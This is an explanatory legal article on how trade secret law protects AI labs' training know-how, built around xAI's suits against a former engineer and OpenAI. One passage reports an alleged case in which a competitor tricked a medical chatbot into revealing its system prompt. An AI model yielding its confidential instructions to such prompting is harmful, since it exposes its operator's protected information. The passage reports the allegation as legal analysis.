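# Trade secret law and AI labs: the xAI lawsuits and what the law can keep inside a company

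## What trade secret law protects and what it lets a company do

Trade secret law gives a business a claim against anyone who wrongfully takes, reveals or uses valuable information that the business has kept confidential. In the United States, the main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016, which lets the owner of a secret sue in federal court. Nearly every state has a similar law. Manufacturers and software firms have long used these laws to protect formulas, customer lists and source code. Companies that build large AI models now use them too, because much of a developer's advantage is knowledge that an employee could take to a competitor. In 2025 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, brought DTSA suits against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, and against its rival OpenAI.

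### Know-how and weights

The model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, software sets the weights by feeding the model text in batches and adjusting them slightly after each batch, so that the model's predictions improve. To produce the file, a lab needs several things the file does not contain: source code that keeps thousands of chips working together, a recipe of settings and stages for the training run, decisions about which data to include, filter or repeat, and a record of failed experiments so that staff don't repeat them. All of this is know-how, whether it is written down or only known to the staff.

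A thief who copies a model's weights can run that model immediately, given enough chips, but learns little about how to build its successor. Someone who obtains the know-how must still pay for a training run, but that run will be cheaper, and so will the runs for later models. Theft of weights is also easier to detect, because weights sit on servers where a lab can watch for large transfers, while an engineer can explain a training trick in conversation.

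In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) call this kind of know-how "algorithmic secrets". They observe that these insights increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons, and they think developers probably neglect the security of these secrets more than that of model weights. They leave open which legal barriers impede corporate espionage against AI developers and how strong those barriers are.

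### Why labs choose secrecy over patents and copyright

In principle, a patent gives stronger protection than trade secret law. It generally lasts twenty years from filing and applies even to a competitor who later invents the same thing independently. In exchange, the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the patent office ordinarily publishes the application eighteen months after filing. These terms suit training methods poorly. Every competitor can read the description, including those in countries where the lab holds no patent, and the lab would struggle to prove infringement because rivals train their models in private. The method may also be obsolete before the patent is granted. Patent law also excludes abstract ideas, and courts have placed many claims to mathematical and software methods in that category.

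Copyright is free and arises as soon as a programmer writes the code, even if the code is never published, but it covers the code as written. Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explain that courts look for "substantial similarity" between the original work and the alleged copy. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, processes and methods of operation from protection. A competitor who learns how a lab trains its models and writes new code to do the same therefore generally does not infringe the lab's copyright.

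Trade secret law protects ideas themselves, with no registration and no fixed term. But protection ends once the information becomes generally known, and a competitor who works it out independently is free to use it. Companies are still turning to trade secret law. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and the scarcity of other intellectual property protection for AI.

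### The definition, with an example

Congress placed the DTSA in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal code, alongside the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and the two laws share a definition of "trade secret". Under that definition, in section 1839(3), information is a trade secret if it is of a suitable kind, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because others lack it.

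Suppose a lab's engineers test forty learning-rate schedules on small models. The *learning rate* is the size of the adjustment that training makes to the weights after each batch, and a schedule is a plan for changing that size over the course of a run. One of the schedules climbs quickly, stays flat for most of the run and then falls in two steps. Models trained with it reach the usual quality with 8% less computing. The lab does not publish the schedule, which saves $8 million on a training run that costs $100 million.

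The definition of a trade secret covers every type of business, financial, scientific, technical and engineering information, including methods, techniques and code, whether or not anyone has written it down. The schedule qualifies as a technique whether it is a line in a settings file or something an engineer remembers.

The lab must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, but its security does not need to be perfect. It has a good case if it restricts the settings file to the training team, has staff sign confidentiality agreements and cuts off their access when they leave. Its case is weak if every contractor can open the file and nobody has signed anything. If the lab lets a researcher show the schedule at a public conference, the schedule is no longer a trade secret.

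*Value from secrecy.* The schedule must be valuable because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it. In 2016 Congress changed the comparison group from "the public" to people who could gain from the information, which makes a large difference in a field with few competitors. If every rival lab already uses this schedule, the claim fails even if the public has never heard of it. The claim also fails if the schedule appears in a published paper, or if a competent engineer would reach it in a day of routine tuning. Here the lab needed forty trials, and a rival without the schedule spends $8 million more on each run of that size, so the lab can argue that it meets this requirement. Lawyers and scholars dispute how many real machine learning techniques would meet it.

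For a civil suit, section 1836(b)(1) also requires the secret to relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. A model that the lab sells over the internet easily meets this requirement.

### What counts as misappropriation

The lab has a claim only against those who misappropriated its secret, not everyone who comes to know it. Under section 1839(5), misappropriation can be acquiring, disclosing or using the secret.

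Acquiring a trade secret is wrongful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, as when an engineer breaks into a restricted folder and copies the schedule. Disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent is wrongful if the person obtained it improperly, knew or should have known that it came from someone who did, or learned it under a duty of confidence. The last of these rules applies to employees most often. An engineer who devised the schedule didn't steal it, but may still be liable for describing it to a new employer. The new employer may be liable for training a model with the schedule if it had reason to know where the schedule came from. A person who received the secret by accident can also be liable for disclosing or using it if they learned of the mistake before materially changing position in reliance on the secret.

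Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. They do not include reverse engineering (working backwards from a product to find out how its maker built it), independent derivation, or any other lawful way of acquiring information.

The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law behind most state statutes, follows the same principle. WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, publishes the Act with its official comments, which cite a 1974 case about a company that had sold and leased a camera without restrictions. The company could not get relief because a buyer could have taken the camera apart and found the alleged secrets within several days. AI labs are in a better position than the camera maker because a customer who uses a model through a website receives its answers, which reveal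 little about the learning-rate schedule. Independent derivation is the larger gap in protection, because rival labs run similar experiments on similar systems and can arrive at the same schedule by themselves.

### What a court can order

Under section 1836(b)(3) of the U.S. Code, a court may issue an injunction against actual or threatened misappropriation and may require steps such as returning or deleting files. If exceptional circumstances would make a ban on use unfair, the court may let the use continue in return for a reasonable royalty, for no longer than the ban could have lasted.

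A court can calculate damages in either of two ways. It may award the owner's actual loss plus any unjust gain to the taker not already counted in that loss, or it may award a reasonable royalty, in effect the licence fee the taker should have paid. If a rival uses the invented schedule once and saves $8 million, and the lab separately proves $3 million in lost sales, the first method yields $11 million.

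If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may add exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary damages, to punish rather than compensate. In the example, the court could add up to $22 million to the $11 million in ordinary damages, for a total of $33 million. It may also make the loser pay the winner's legal fees in such a case, or if the owner brought its claim in bad faith. The owner has three years to sue from the day it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

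The most drastic remedy is seizure without notice, under section 1836(b)(2). In extraordinary circumstances, a judge may send federal officers to take property before its holder knows of the application. The owner of the secret must show that it is likely to win, that it faces immediate and irreparable harm, and that the holder has both the secret and the property to be seized. It must also show that the holder would evade an ordinary court order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The court keeps what the officers seize and must hold a hearing within seven days unless the people affected agree to another date. The owner posts security beforehand, and anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue the owner. Officers can seize a laptop that holds the settings file, but the procedure doesn't help if an engineer has memorised the schedule.

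### Jobs and whistleblowers

Congress limited the injunctions that courts can issue against people who change employers. Under section 1836(b)(3)(A)(i), a court may not prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship. It may put conditions on the new job, such as keeping an engineer off a particular project for a time, but only based on evidence of threatened misappropriation and not merely on what the person knows. The order also may not conflict with a state law that forbids restraints on lawful work.

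Section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code protects whistleblowers from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects disclosures in court documents filed under seal, and an employee who sues over retaliation may use the secret in that case under similar safeguards. An employer must mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants, or refer there to a policy document on reporting suspected violations. Otherwise, it cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from a worker who received no notice.

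The immunity does not cover a disclosure to a journalist, or a report about a dangerous practice that the employee does not suspect is illegal. It also does not excuse breaking into files the employee had no right to open.

### The criminal offences

The Economic Espionage Act makes some takings of trade secrets a federal crime. A company can refer a case to the authorities, but prosecutors decide whether to charge, and they must prove intent as well as the taking. The Act's two offences also cover attempts and conspiracies, and both can apply to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if an act that furthered the offence took place in the United States.

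The maximum penalties below come from the U.S. Code, except for the individual fine under section 1832, which comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2013).

| Offence | Intent | Maximum for a person | Maximum fine for an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | Intending or knowing that the offence will benefit a foreign government, or an entity or agent of one | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | The greater of $10 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation |
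| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Intending to benefit someone other than the owner, and intending or knowing that the owner will suffer harm | 10 years in prison and a fine of $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater | The greater of $5 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation |

Prosecutors often have other charges available for the same conduct, among them computer fraud and wire fraud, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes.

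The difference in intent was decisive in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The material described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, so it was know-how rather than weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August a federal judge overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with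 the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing the remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### What California changes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so California law shapes many of these disputes. The federal DTSA leaves state remedies in place, so a lab there can sue under both the DTSA and the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act (CUTSA).

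CUTSA's definition, in section 3426.1(d) of the California Legislature's *California Code, Civil Code*, closely resembles the federal one but has no clause about information that others could readily ascertain. ALFA International, a network of law firms, lists this omission among the state's departures from the uniform act. A defendant in California can still argue as a defence that the learning-rate schedule was easy to find by proper means, but the lab does not have to disprove this to establish that it owned a secret. CUTSA also displaces other state civil claims that rest on the same taking. A lab therefore cannot add an unfair competition claim over the schedule in case its trade secret claim fails, though it can still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

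In a noncompete agreement, an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Most states enforce these agreements if their length and geographical reach are reasonable, as the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains. California voids them, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*. The state's supreme court applied that section to employees in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* in 2008. In 2023 the legislature wrote the court's reading into the statute, which now voids a noncompete in an employment contract "no matter how narrowly tailored". *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) added section 16600.5, which makes void noncompetes unenforceable wherever and whenever the parties signed them. A lab therefore can't avoid California's rule by having an engineer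 sign a noncompete in a more permissive state before moving to San Francisco.

Confidentiality agreements remain enforceable in California. One ruling in Trellis' *Non-Solicitation Clauses in California*, a collection of trial court decisions, upheld a covenant to the extent that it barred a former employee from using the firm's confidential information to compete. An engineer who devised a learning-rate schedule can thus leave and immediately join a competitor, and the old employer has no claim until it can show that the engineer has taken the schedule to the new job, or that there is a real threat of that.

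## Which machine learning know-how counts as a secret, and for how long

An engineer who moves to a rival lab brings years of knowledge, and the old employer owns only part of it. The employer must identify a specific piece of that knowledge and show that it meets the legal definition of a trade secret before a court considers whether the engineer took anything. Few rulings deal directly with machine learning, so most guidance comes from older software cases and from disputes over hardware.

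### Four kinds of know-how

A lab's training code is the easiest case. The legal scholar Camilla Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, lists the parts of a generative AI system that a company might protect, including code, algorithms, training data and the way the developer trained and fine-tuned the model. Courts have let software companies claim secrecy in source code even after selling the program widely, because buyers usually receive a compiled version that is difficult to turn back into source. A lab that only sells answers over the internet reveals even less. But much of a lab's code base consists of open-source libraries and textbook methods, which it can't claim just because it stores them with its own work. It can claim what its staff wrote, and sometimes an unusual combination of public parts.

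Publication ends secrecy only in what the paper discloses. If another group publishes a paper recommending the two-step learning-rate schedule from the earlier example, the lab loses its claim to the schedule's shape. It may keep a claim to the settings the paper leaves out, such as when each step comes, how large it is, and how both should change for a bigger model, depending on how much work a competent rival would need to find them. The lab has no secret in those settings if a weekend of small test runs produces ones that are nearly as good, but it probably does if finding good settings takes hundreds of runs.

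The lab also has a record of the 39 schedules it rejected. Under the official comments to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, such negative results can qualify as trade secrets, since a competitor would gain a lot from knowing that an expensive line of research fails. A spreadsheet of failed runs is therefore as protectable as the winning schedule. Enforcement is harder, because skipping a dead end leaves no trace in a rival's code. A court can order the rival to delete a copied spreadsheet, but it can hardly order an engineer to repeat an experiment they know will fail.

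An engineer's sense of what tends to work is mostly general skill and knowledge, which a worker may use for any employer. IPWatchdog's *Beyond State Law* (2025) explains that a plaintiff must separate its secret both from general knowledge in the trade and from the special knowledge of people skilled in it. An engineer may therefore use expertise that took ten years to acquire at a new job if other experts share it.

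An engineer might remember that training often becomes unstable when the learning rate is too high, but any practitioner knows that, so it isn't a secret. The engineer might also remember that the lab first lowers the learning rate 82% of the way through a run. That is a specific result of the lab's own experiments, and the lab can claim it as a trade secret even if the engineer never copied a file. A rule of thumb, such as that stepped learning rate schedules beat smooth ones on very large models, falls between these two cases. The engineer learned it from one employer's experiments, but now holds it as professional judgment and may not remember where it came from.

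The small number of frontier labs makes the line harder to draw. Suppose four labs have each discovered the rule of thumb privately and nobody has published it. Most of those who could profit from it already have it, so a claim against one of the four would be weak. A fifth lab that hires the engineer is in a different position because it gains something new. The statute doesn't say how many rivals must know something before it counts as generally known.

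### Describing the secret to a court

A company that sues must identify its secret, and the two sides usually disagree about when. During discovery, when each party hands over relevant documents, the suing lab may get to see its rival's training code. If it hasn't yet committed to a list of secrets, it can look for similarities and then write a list to match. But the lab may not know what the engineer took until it sees the rival's documents, and it doesn't want to give a competitor a detailed guide to its best methods.

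California's trade secret statute, CUTSA, favours defendants by requiring a company to describe its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before discovery on them begins. The trial judge in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* applied that standard to a claim under the federal statute, the DTSA, and struck all but two of Quintara's alleged secrets, according to the National Law Review. Quintara then lost at trial. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed the order striking the secrets. Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Issues Important Decision Concerning Identification of Trade Secrets* (2025) explains that California's early deadline does not apply to claims brought solely under the DTSA. A lab that sues only under federal law can therefore start with a less detailed list and refine it as it learns more. But it can't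 count on staying vague for long, because trial judges can still manage the disclosure of secrets, as Skadden's *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (2025) points out.

A plaintiff must eventually describe its trade secret specifically. In *T2 Modus v. Williams-Arowolo* (2023), a federal court in Texas held that a plaintiff can't merely describe what its technology does or the results it produces, or use labels such as "artificial intelligence" (discussed in Law360's *Untangling the Legal Complexities of Trade Secrets and AI*, 2024). By that standard, "our method for training models with 8% less computing" would fail, while a page giving the position and size of each step would probably pass. Baake's *The Goldilocks Problem* observes that plaintiffs with valuable and secret AI programs often lose because they describe them at the wrong level of detail.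 The description must be clear enough for a layperson to understand and detailed enough to distinguish the secret from what specialists already know.

Neural networks complicate this further, because owners often can't explain how their networks reach answers. Villasenor's *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency* (2024) argues that a company should be able to own a secret in an algorithm whose workings it can't explain. To sue over it, however, the company must be able to get enough information to describe the algorithm in sufficient detail. This is less of an obstacle for training know-how, because a lab can write down the numbers even if nobody understands why two steps work better than a smooth curve. A trained model is harder to describe in words, but its owner can at least produce the file of weights.

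In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Villasenor (2025) called for checks on overly broad trade secret claims, which could chill the marketplace. Engineers have a direct interest in such checks because, if a lab can keep its list of secrets vague, a former employee can't tell which parts of their own experience are safe to use.

### Who must prove that a secret was hard to find

Even if a lab describes its schedule perfectly, it may face the argument that anyone could have found it. In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* which side has the burden of proof on that question under the DTSA, and overturned a $40 million verdict.

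Comet and XP make components used to manufacture computer chips. In February 2018 three senior engineers left Comet for XP with thousands of confidential files, and in nine days they delivered complete designs and a development plan for XP's new products. While still at Comet, one of them had offered a headhunter a "turnkey" design on a call, and the headhunter sent a recording of it to XP's chief executive. The jury found that XP had misappropriated three secrets. It awarded $20 million in compensation and another $20 million as punishment, and the judge added over $17 million in legal fees.

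The mistake arose because Comet, which had sued under both federal and California law, dropped its California claims during the trial to simplify the case. That left only the DTSA, under which the owner must prove that its secret was not readily ascertainable, whereas California law leaves it to the defence to prove that it was. XP asked the judge to correct the jury instructions, but the judge refused. The appeals court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial on the three secrets. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that Comet's evidence was so strong that the jury would probably have reached the same verdict anyway. In September 2026 Comet asked the Supreme Court for an extension of time, attaching the Ninth Circuit ruling, so the case may go further.

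The federal test concerns what an expert in the field *could* have learned by proper means, so XP's conduct was irrelevant to it. XP's expert testified that an engineer could measure the dimensions of products already on the market, and that patents and product bulletins disclosed other parts of what Comet claimed. Comet replied that its test data, knowledge of material properties and the strategy behind its design choices were not available that way. Two AI labs would have a similar dispute over a published method with unpublished settings. A rival caught with those settings on its servers could call an expert to testify that a competent team would have found them in a week of tuning. That defence is much weaker under California law, because the defendant must actually have obtained the information lawfully. A lab suing in California therefore has good reason to keep its state claim alongside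 the federal one, even though it must then identify its secrets earlier.

Comet also had trouble because it asked for one sum per secret, based on everything it had spent on development. The judges couldn't tell how much of that money had gone into the parts that others could have worked out. A lab that claims its entire code base would have the same problem. Recording what each group of experiments cost would help avoid it.

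Sprankling suggests in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* that AI may make more information readily ascertainable, which would end its protection sooner. If a rival's AI agents can run forty small experiments overnight for little money, a training schedule that once took engineers several months to find may no longer qualify as a trade secret.

### Learning from a model's answers

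A competitor can also try to learn from a lab's product. In *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to an existing model and trains a new one to imitate its answers. When Hrdy asked a panel in 2023 whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, several panellists laughed. By early 2025 OpenAI was alleging that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done something like it, and Hrdy concluded that at least partial reverse engineering was possible. DeepSeek says it developed its model independently.

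Reverse engineering is lawful, so it matters whether distillation counts as reverse engineering. A customer who questions a model can be seen as like someone who buys a machine and takes it apart, but mass querying can also be seen as closer to breaking into a computer. Hrdy (2025), in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, notes that courts in software cases have treated data scraping as improper means, especially where the terms of use prohibited it. According to Rutgers Law, Hrdy found that the terms of companies such as OpenAI limit users' ability to reverse engineer their models and even include noncompete provisions. Hrdy doubts, however, that mass-market terms put ordinary users under a duty of confidentiality. If they don't, a developer would have to show that the method of extraction was itself improper.

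In an early test case, OpenEvidence, which offers a medical chatbot, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. It alleged that Pathway had used another person's medical identification number to get unlimited access to the chatbot, then tricked it into revealing its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that guide a model's responses. OpenEvidence called these instructions its "crown jewel". The alleged impersonation makes the claim of improper means fairly strong, but it is less certain that the prompt was a secret. Hrdy's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025) holds that a company has arguably not taken reasonable precautions if simple prompting can extract the information. The case against Pathway ended after another defendant, Doximity, bought the company, but the suit against Doximity was continuing as of October 2025.

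A court that disapproves of distillation still has to find that the competitor acquired a secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* places weights and training methods comfortably within the definition of a trade secret and calls the status of a model's outputs the harder question. It is hard to see how answers that a lab sends to millions of customers could be secret. Distillation can reproduce much of what a model does, but a rival that wants the training schedule or the record of failed experiments still needs a leak, an engineer from the lab or its own research.

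### A claim of secrecy that was too general

xAI has already lost one round for failing to say what its secrets were, in a suit against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. A state law known as AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics that include the sources of the data and its quantity. xAI sued in December 2025. It argued, among other things, that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, and so would take its property in violation of the Constitution.

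In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case proceeds. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too abstract (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). He complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI acknowledged that AI companies use overlapping datasets and said that the differences matter competitively. But it never alleged that its own datasets were unique, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

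xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18. It had not ruled by November 28, and the duty to publish remains in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI contends that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect. That is plausible for an unusual source, but the summaries published so far are very broad. OpenAI's refers to public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, none of which would surprise a competitor. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that supports the law, stresses in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that companies don't have to publish weights or source code.

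Some scholars suspect that companies claim secrecy for reasons unrelated to competition. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that such claims can mask self-serving behaviour, and that developers can usually disclose the characteristics of training data without harming innovation. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Sonia Katyal similarly treats trade secrecy as an obstacle to finding discrimination in software, and looks to whistleblowers as one remedy. Neither criticism does much to weaken a secrecy claim over something like a learning-rate schedule, which outsiders have little need to see and a rival would use immediately.

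### The argument from speed

Suppose a lab has a real secret, describes it well and can prove that it was hard to find. There is still an argument that the law moves too slowly to help:

1. A technique stops being a trade secret once it becomes generally known.
2. Machine learning techniques become generally known within months.
3. A lawsuit takes longer than that.
4. Therefore, trade secret law can't keep a technique inside a lab.

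The end of secrecy doesn't erase liability for earlier use. If a rival trains a model with a stolen schedule in March and someone publishes the schedule in June, the rival still owes damages for the March run. In *Comet*, the jury awarded the development costs XP had avoided, although XP hadn't yet released a product using the secrets. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act and California's version of it, a judge may also extend an injunction for a reasonable time after the secret becomes public, to remove the commercial advantage left from the taker's head start. The Ninth Circuit approved this approach in *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing* (1965), a dispute over tape recorders. It upheld a two-year ban, roughly the time a legitimate competitor would have needed to build a similar machine after the information became public.

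Evidence for the second premise is suggestive but thin. Edwin Mansfield's survey of 100 American firms, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), found that details of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. AI methods can spread faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without publishing the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably, and published a paper describing its own method, reinforcement learning that rewards the model for correct answers to problems a computer can check. The general idea had spread within months, but DeepSeek did not release its training data or training code, so other developers had to reconstruct that part of the know-how. Techniques that nobody publishes may stay secret even longer, but how long is hard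 to measure because unpublished leaks leave little evidence.

*Comet* supports the third premise. The engineers left in 2018, and in 2026 the appeals court sent the case back for another trial. Even a suit that fails early can take months. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, and the judge dismissed the case for good the following June, as Law360's *Judge Tosses xAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports. Emergency orders are much faster, and xAI obtained one against Xuechen Li within days of suing. They work best when the lab already knows who took what. A judge can easily write an order to surrender a laptop and check that it was followed, but has far more trouble writing one about a technique that an engineer may have mentioned in a meeting.

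The conclusion also overlooks deterrence, which can work even if a judgment comes after the technique is no longer secret. In the earlier example, a rival saved $8 million by using the schedule and faced up to $33 million in damages. Copying is still profitable on average if the rival thinks its chance of having to pay that sum is below about 24%. The real chance may well be lower for a single trick passed on in conversation, but it is likely to be much higher for a copied code base, which leaves download logs and is useful for years. The damages for a code base would be larger too. The engineer would get little of the $8 million and could lose a career. Fear of a lawsuit will probably stop most engineers from copying files when they leave, but they will still remember what worked.

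## When a departing engineer has taken a secret

The dispute over Xuechen Li's departure from xAI is about files, the easiest form of know-how for a court to deal with. Even so, the case has run for more than a year, and at first it depended more on a contract than on trade secret law.

### What xAI alleges

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers and helped train Grok, the company's AI model. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he sold about $7 million of his shares with the company's help in two sales, in June and July 2025, and received $4.7 million on July 23 and $2.2 million on July 25. xAI alleges that on July 25 he also copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage, after renaming and compressing them, and deleted his browser history and system logs.

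Li resigned on July 28 to join OpenAI. xAI says he had already accepted the job by then. OpenAI says it made the offer on July 28 and he accepted by August 1, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. On August 1, his last day, Li signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents. xAI's security software had logged the upload, but the company noticed it only during a routine review on August 11, eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI.

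On August 14 Li met xAI at its lawyers' offices with a criminal defence lawyer. xAI says that at this meeting and another the next day he admitted taking the files and covering his tracks, and that he put the admissions in a handwritten statement. On August 18 he signed an agreement letting xAI's experts search his accounts and devices. The company alleges that he had changed the password to the most important account on August 11, after receiving its demand letter, and that he failed to provide the new one and then said he couldn't remember it. Its experts also found accounts he hadn't listed. xAI sued on August 28. Li denies wrongdoing.

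The complaint describes Li's conduct in detail but the secrets only vaguely, as "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT". That description would not be enough for xAI to win at trial. But xAI also sued for breach of Li's confidentiality agreement, which covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. For that claim, xAI doesn't have to prove that each file is legally a trade secret.

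### The restraining order

At the hearing on September 2, Li's lawyer conceded early on that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported. The argument was about its terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Judge Rita Lin signed the same day, had four main parts:

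1. Within three business days, Li had to surrender his personal devices and online accounts, with their passwords, for up to 14 days so that experts could find and delete xAI's information. He also had to return any paper copies and list every place where he had kept the material.
2. He could not use, copy or share the information. He also could not destroy it, or delete emails and messages from his time at xAI, because they might be evidence.
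3. He could have no role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. Until then he also could not discuss generative AI with a competitor's staff, suppliers or customers. Read literally, that includes anyone who pays for ChatGPT.
4. He had to answer written questions under oath and produce documents within seven days, and give a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) within ten.

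Most of this wording comes from the requests at the end of xAI's complaint. Lin's changes made the order less restrictive for Li. He could buy new devices and open new accounts if he moved nothing onto them from the old ones, and the order didn't cover devices and accounts he hadn't used since joining xAI.

The harder problem was the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give testimony that could incriminate them. The day before xAI sued, FBI agents had searched Li's home, car, hotel room and person. They took three phones, several computers and a flash drive, according to court filings described by Beck Reed Riden. Li's lawyers argued that listing where he had stored xAI's files would amount to a confession. Handing over a device can also count as testimony, because doing so concedes that the device exists and that the person controls it.

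Lin gave Li one day to name the parts of the order he would refuse to obey, and asked both sides for short briefs by September 8. She saw no apparent Fifth Amendment problem in the bans on using material, destroying it or working on generative AI, which Li could obey without disclosing anything. On September 9 she ruled that he had to attend the deposition and respond to xAI's questions, but could refuse to answer individual questions on Fifth Amendment grounds. She also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties. Silence is riskier for Li in the civil case than in a criminal one, because a civil jury may be allowed to hold it against him.

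The written restraining order describes xAI's motion as an attempt to stop breaches of the confidentiality agreement. It says the evidence justifies temporary relief and refers to Lin's statements at the hearing for the reasons. Beck Reed Riden treat the order as a finding that xAI would probably win its trade secret claim, but the written order contains no such finding, nor does it find that any particular file was a trade secret.

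OpenAI withdrew its offer, and Li never worked there, which later weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. Lin scheduled a hearing on a longer injunction for December 2, 2025. When she dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, she said xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees, according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026). TNW (2026) reported that the case against Li was still active in June. There is no public report of a trial, a criminal charge against Li or a ruling on the longer injunction.

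### Why California rejects inevitable disclosure

Under the doctrine of *inevitable disclosure*, some American courts would have let xAI argue that Li couldn't do a similar job at OpenAI without drawing on what he knew, whether or not he had taken any files. In the best-known example, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for about five months. The manager knew PepsiCo's plans for its sports drinks, which competed with Quaker's Gatorade.

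California rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Whyte, a sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, left for its competitor Kwikset. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. Schlage argued that he would inevitably use its pricing and marketing plans when he negotiated with the same retailers. The appeals court refused to stop him. It reasoned that the doctrine would turn a confidentiality agreement into a noncompete, which California forbids, after the employer had hired the employee without one.

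The doctrine addresses a real difficulty, because an engineer who knows a training recipe can't forget it, and the old employer will rarely find out if the engineer uses it. But the same is true of nearly everyone who trains models at a leading lab. If a court accepted the argument against one of them, it would have trouble rejecting it against the rest, and few could then change jobs without their employer's consent.

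The ban on Li's working for a competitor differed from a noncompete because it depended on evidence that he had xAI's files, and it was to end once the files were gone. A noncompete applies to everyone who signed it, including people who took nothing, and it lasts for a set time whatever they do. Li's ban also covered only generative AI, so in theory OpenAI could have hired him for something else.

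In practice the difference was smaller, because nearly all of OpenAI's technical work involves generative AI and the ban lasted until xAI, a competitor with no reason to hurry, confirmed that the files were gone. If an engineer really has forgotten a password, or stays silent on a criminal lawyer's advice, confirmation could take months. A judge could reduce this problem by having a neutral expert certify the deletion, or by setting a date on which the ban ends unless the company shows that files remain.

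### Three engineers who leave

Suppose three engineers leave the lab that developed the two-step learning-rate schedule, and all of them join the same competitor in California.

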